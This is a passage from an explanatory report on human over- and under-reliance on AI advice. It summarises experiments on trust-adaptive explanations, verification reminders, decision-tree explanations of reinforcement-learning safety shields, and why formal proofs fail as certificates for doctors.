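If some people accept too much advice and others too little, the same explanation may not suit both. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed the explanation according to each user's trust. Laypeople each answered 30 school science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

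Trust and reliance were closely linked here. Among doctors whose first answer differed from the AI's, those with high trust switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% for the other doctors.

The system added reasons for its answer when a user's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The table gives the range of improvements across two groups of laypeople and one of doctors, counting only moments of low or high trust. "Combined errors" means the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate.

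| User's trust | What the system added | Fall in the targeted error | Fall in combined errors | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance: 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| High | Reasons it might be wrong | Over-reliance: 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

Explanations that appeared every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Forcing laypeople to wait ten seconds before their final answer also helped, reducing over-reliance when trust was high. A false ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" achieved little when trust was low. People who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit in the first row may have come from the wait.

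Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the experiment with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. At moments of high trust, people still over-relied on the model, accepting 42% of the wrong answers they had first disagreed with, but this was a useful improvement on 56%.

A hospital would find this approach hard to copy because the system needs an estimate of how much the doctor trusts it. The experiment got this by asking participants after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust participants reported. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, which doctors seldom do in practice. Only 20 doctors took part in each condition.

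Guaranteed systems raise a further difficulty because users are right to place high trust in the guaranteed part. Warning a doctor that the system's limit on fluids might be wrong would mislead her if the patient's record is correct. Any reasons for doubt she is given should concern only what the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the patient's kidney function.

### Less reliance on good advice as well

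An intervention that makes people reject more bad advice may also make them reject more good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested for this with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered first and then saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right half the time. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that didn't state the answer. The figures below are for logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

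| Version of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes lowered the share of wrong advice that people followed, but only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. That result is shaky because it was the only significant one among 12 comparisons of this ratio with the plain version's across the two tasks. Chance alone would produce a result that strong in about one test in 25. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that never changes.

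Highlighting could do harm when the adviser is usually right, as in most products, even though it looks harmless when half the advice is wrong. Suppose the adviser were right in 95% of disagreements and people followed right and wrong advice at the rates in the table. The share of good decisions about whether to follow the advice would fall from about 65% with plain advice to 53% with highlighting. People would probably adapt to a better adviser, so this calculation shows only that tests in which half the advice is wrong understate the harm, not by how much.

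In the jar task, leaving the final calculation out of the advice raised the share of people who ignored harmful advice from 15% to 43%, but it cut the share who made any use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people decided the calculation wasn't worth doing, which fits the effort-based account. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so they had little chance of noticing their own mistakes.

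### Explaining what a shield blocks

A shield already contains evidence about safety, because software has worked out which actions could lead to harm. This evidence is usually a table of situations and allowed actions that is too large for anyone to read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn the table into decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions that end in a label.

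Their example is a car that is four metres from an obstacle and wants to keep its speed. The explanation has three levels:

1. The first tree classifies the situation. In a "safe" situation every action is allowed, in a "critical" one only some are, and in a "dangerous" one every action carries too much risk although no harm has happened yet. In an "unsafe" one the rule is already broken. Here the situation is critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
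2. The second tree shows which actions are allowed and why. Only braking is, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
3. The last tree follows the blocked action forward. If the car keeps its speed, it will be two metres from the obstacle at the next step, and then even braking will end in a collision.

Rieder and colleagues call these explanations "case-based" because the second and third trees concern the present situation, not because the system looks up similar past cases. The trees reproduce the shield's classifications exactly, so they avoid the errors of explanations that only approximate a system. They are also much smaller than a single tree for the whole shield. For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries and a single tree for all of it had 555 nodes. The first-level tree had 57 nodes, and the second-level trees averaged 45.

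Rieder and colleagues measure the clarity of their decision trees only by size. They leave user testing and wording for non-specialists to future work. There is some reason to doubt that the trees would help users, since decision trees didn't help people spot bad specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment. But a user of these trees asks about one action in one situation, which should be easier than judging a whole rule.

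The method would suit the invented drug whose level must stay between 4 and 10 and halves before each dose. For a patient at level 6 who always follows the advice, the explanation could be simple enough for a nurse to check in her head: "Critical, because the level is below 8. Doses of 2 and 4 are allowed, but a dose of 0 is not, because half of 6 is 3."

The most valuable part of an explanation may be the assumption it reveals. Suppose a patient at level 10 has failing kidneys and loses only a quarter of the drug between doses. The shield assumes the patient loses half, so it would allow a dose of 4, predicting a level of 9 when the level would actually reach 11.5. A doctor who sees "half of 10" in the explanation can object that this patient doesn't clear half the drug. If the screen shows only the first tree's label, she sees "safe", because every dose is allowed at level 10, and has nothing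 to object to. An explanation built from the shield's model can help her catch such an error only if it displays the model's assumptions.

### A certificate the user cannot read

Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that is hard to find but quick to check. For example, a computer can take an impractically long time to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

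Proofs have the same useful property, since a small program can check the AI-written ones line by line, but a doctor at the bedside can't check them that way. Fok and Weld draw on older research by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos into when one member of a group can convince the others of a right answer. The group needs a shared language and enough information to settle the question. The members who couldn't find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and the member who found it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A formal proof on a hospital screen doesn't meet the first condition, because it isn't in a language the doctor shares.

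So if the doctor can't read a certificate, it doesn't help her tell safe advice from unsafe advice. It works like a seal for her, although it may also make her feel better informed, as the proof did in the robo-adviser experiment.

But she can often check the assumptions, because she may know something about the patient's heart that isn't in the record. A screen could show the question "No heart failure recorded. Is that correct?", which she could answer in a few seconds from her own knowledge. By the reasoning about effort, she is much more likely to do this than to study a proof. Nobody seems to have tested such a question against an ordinary explanation. If it appeared with every prescription, she would probably soon click "yes" without reading it.
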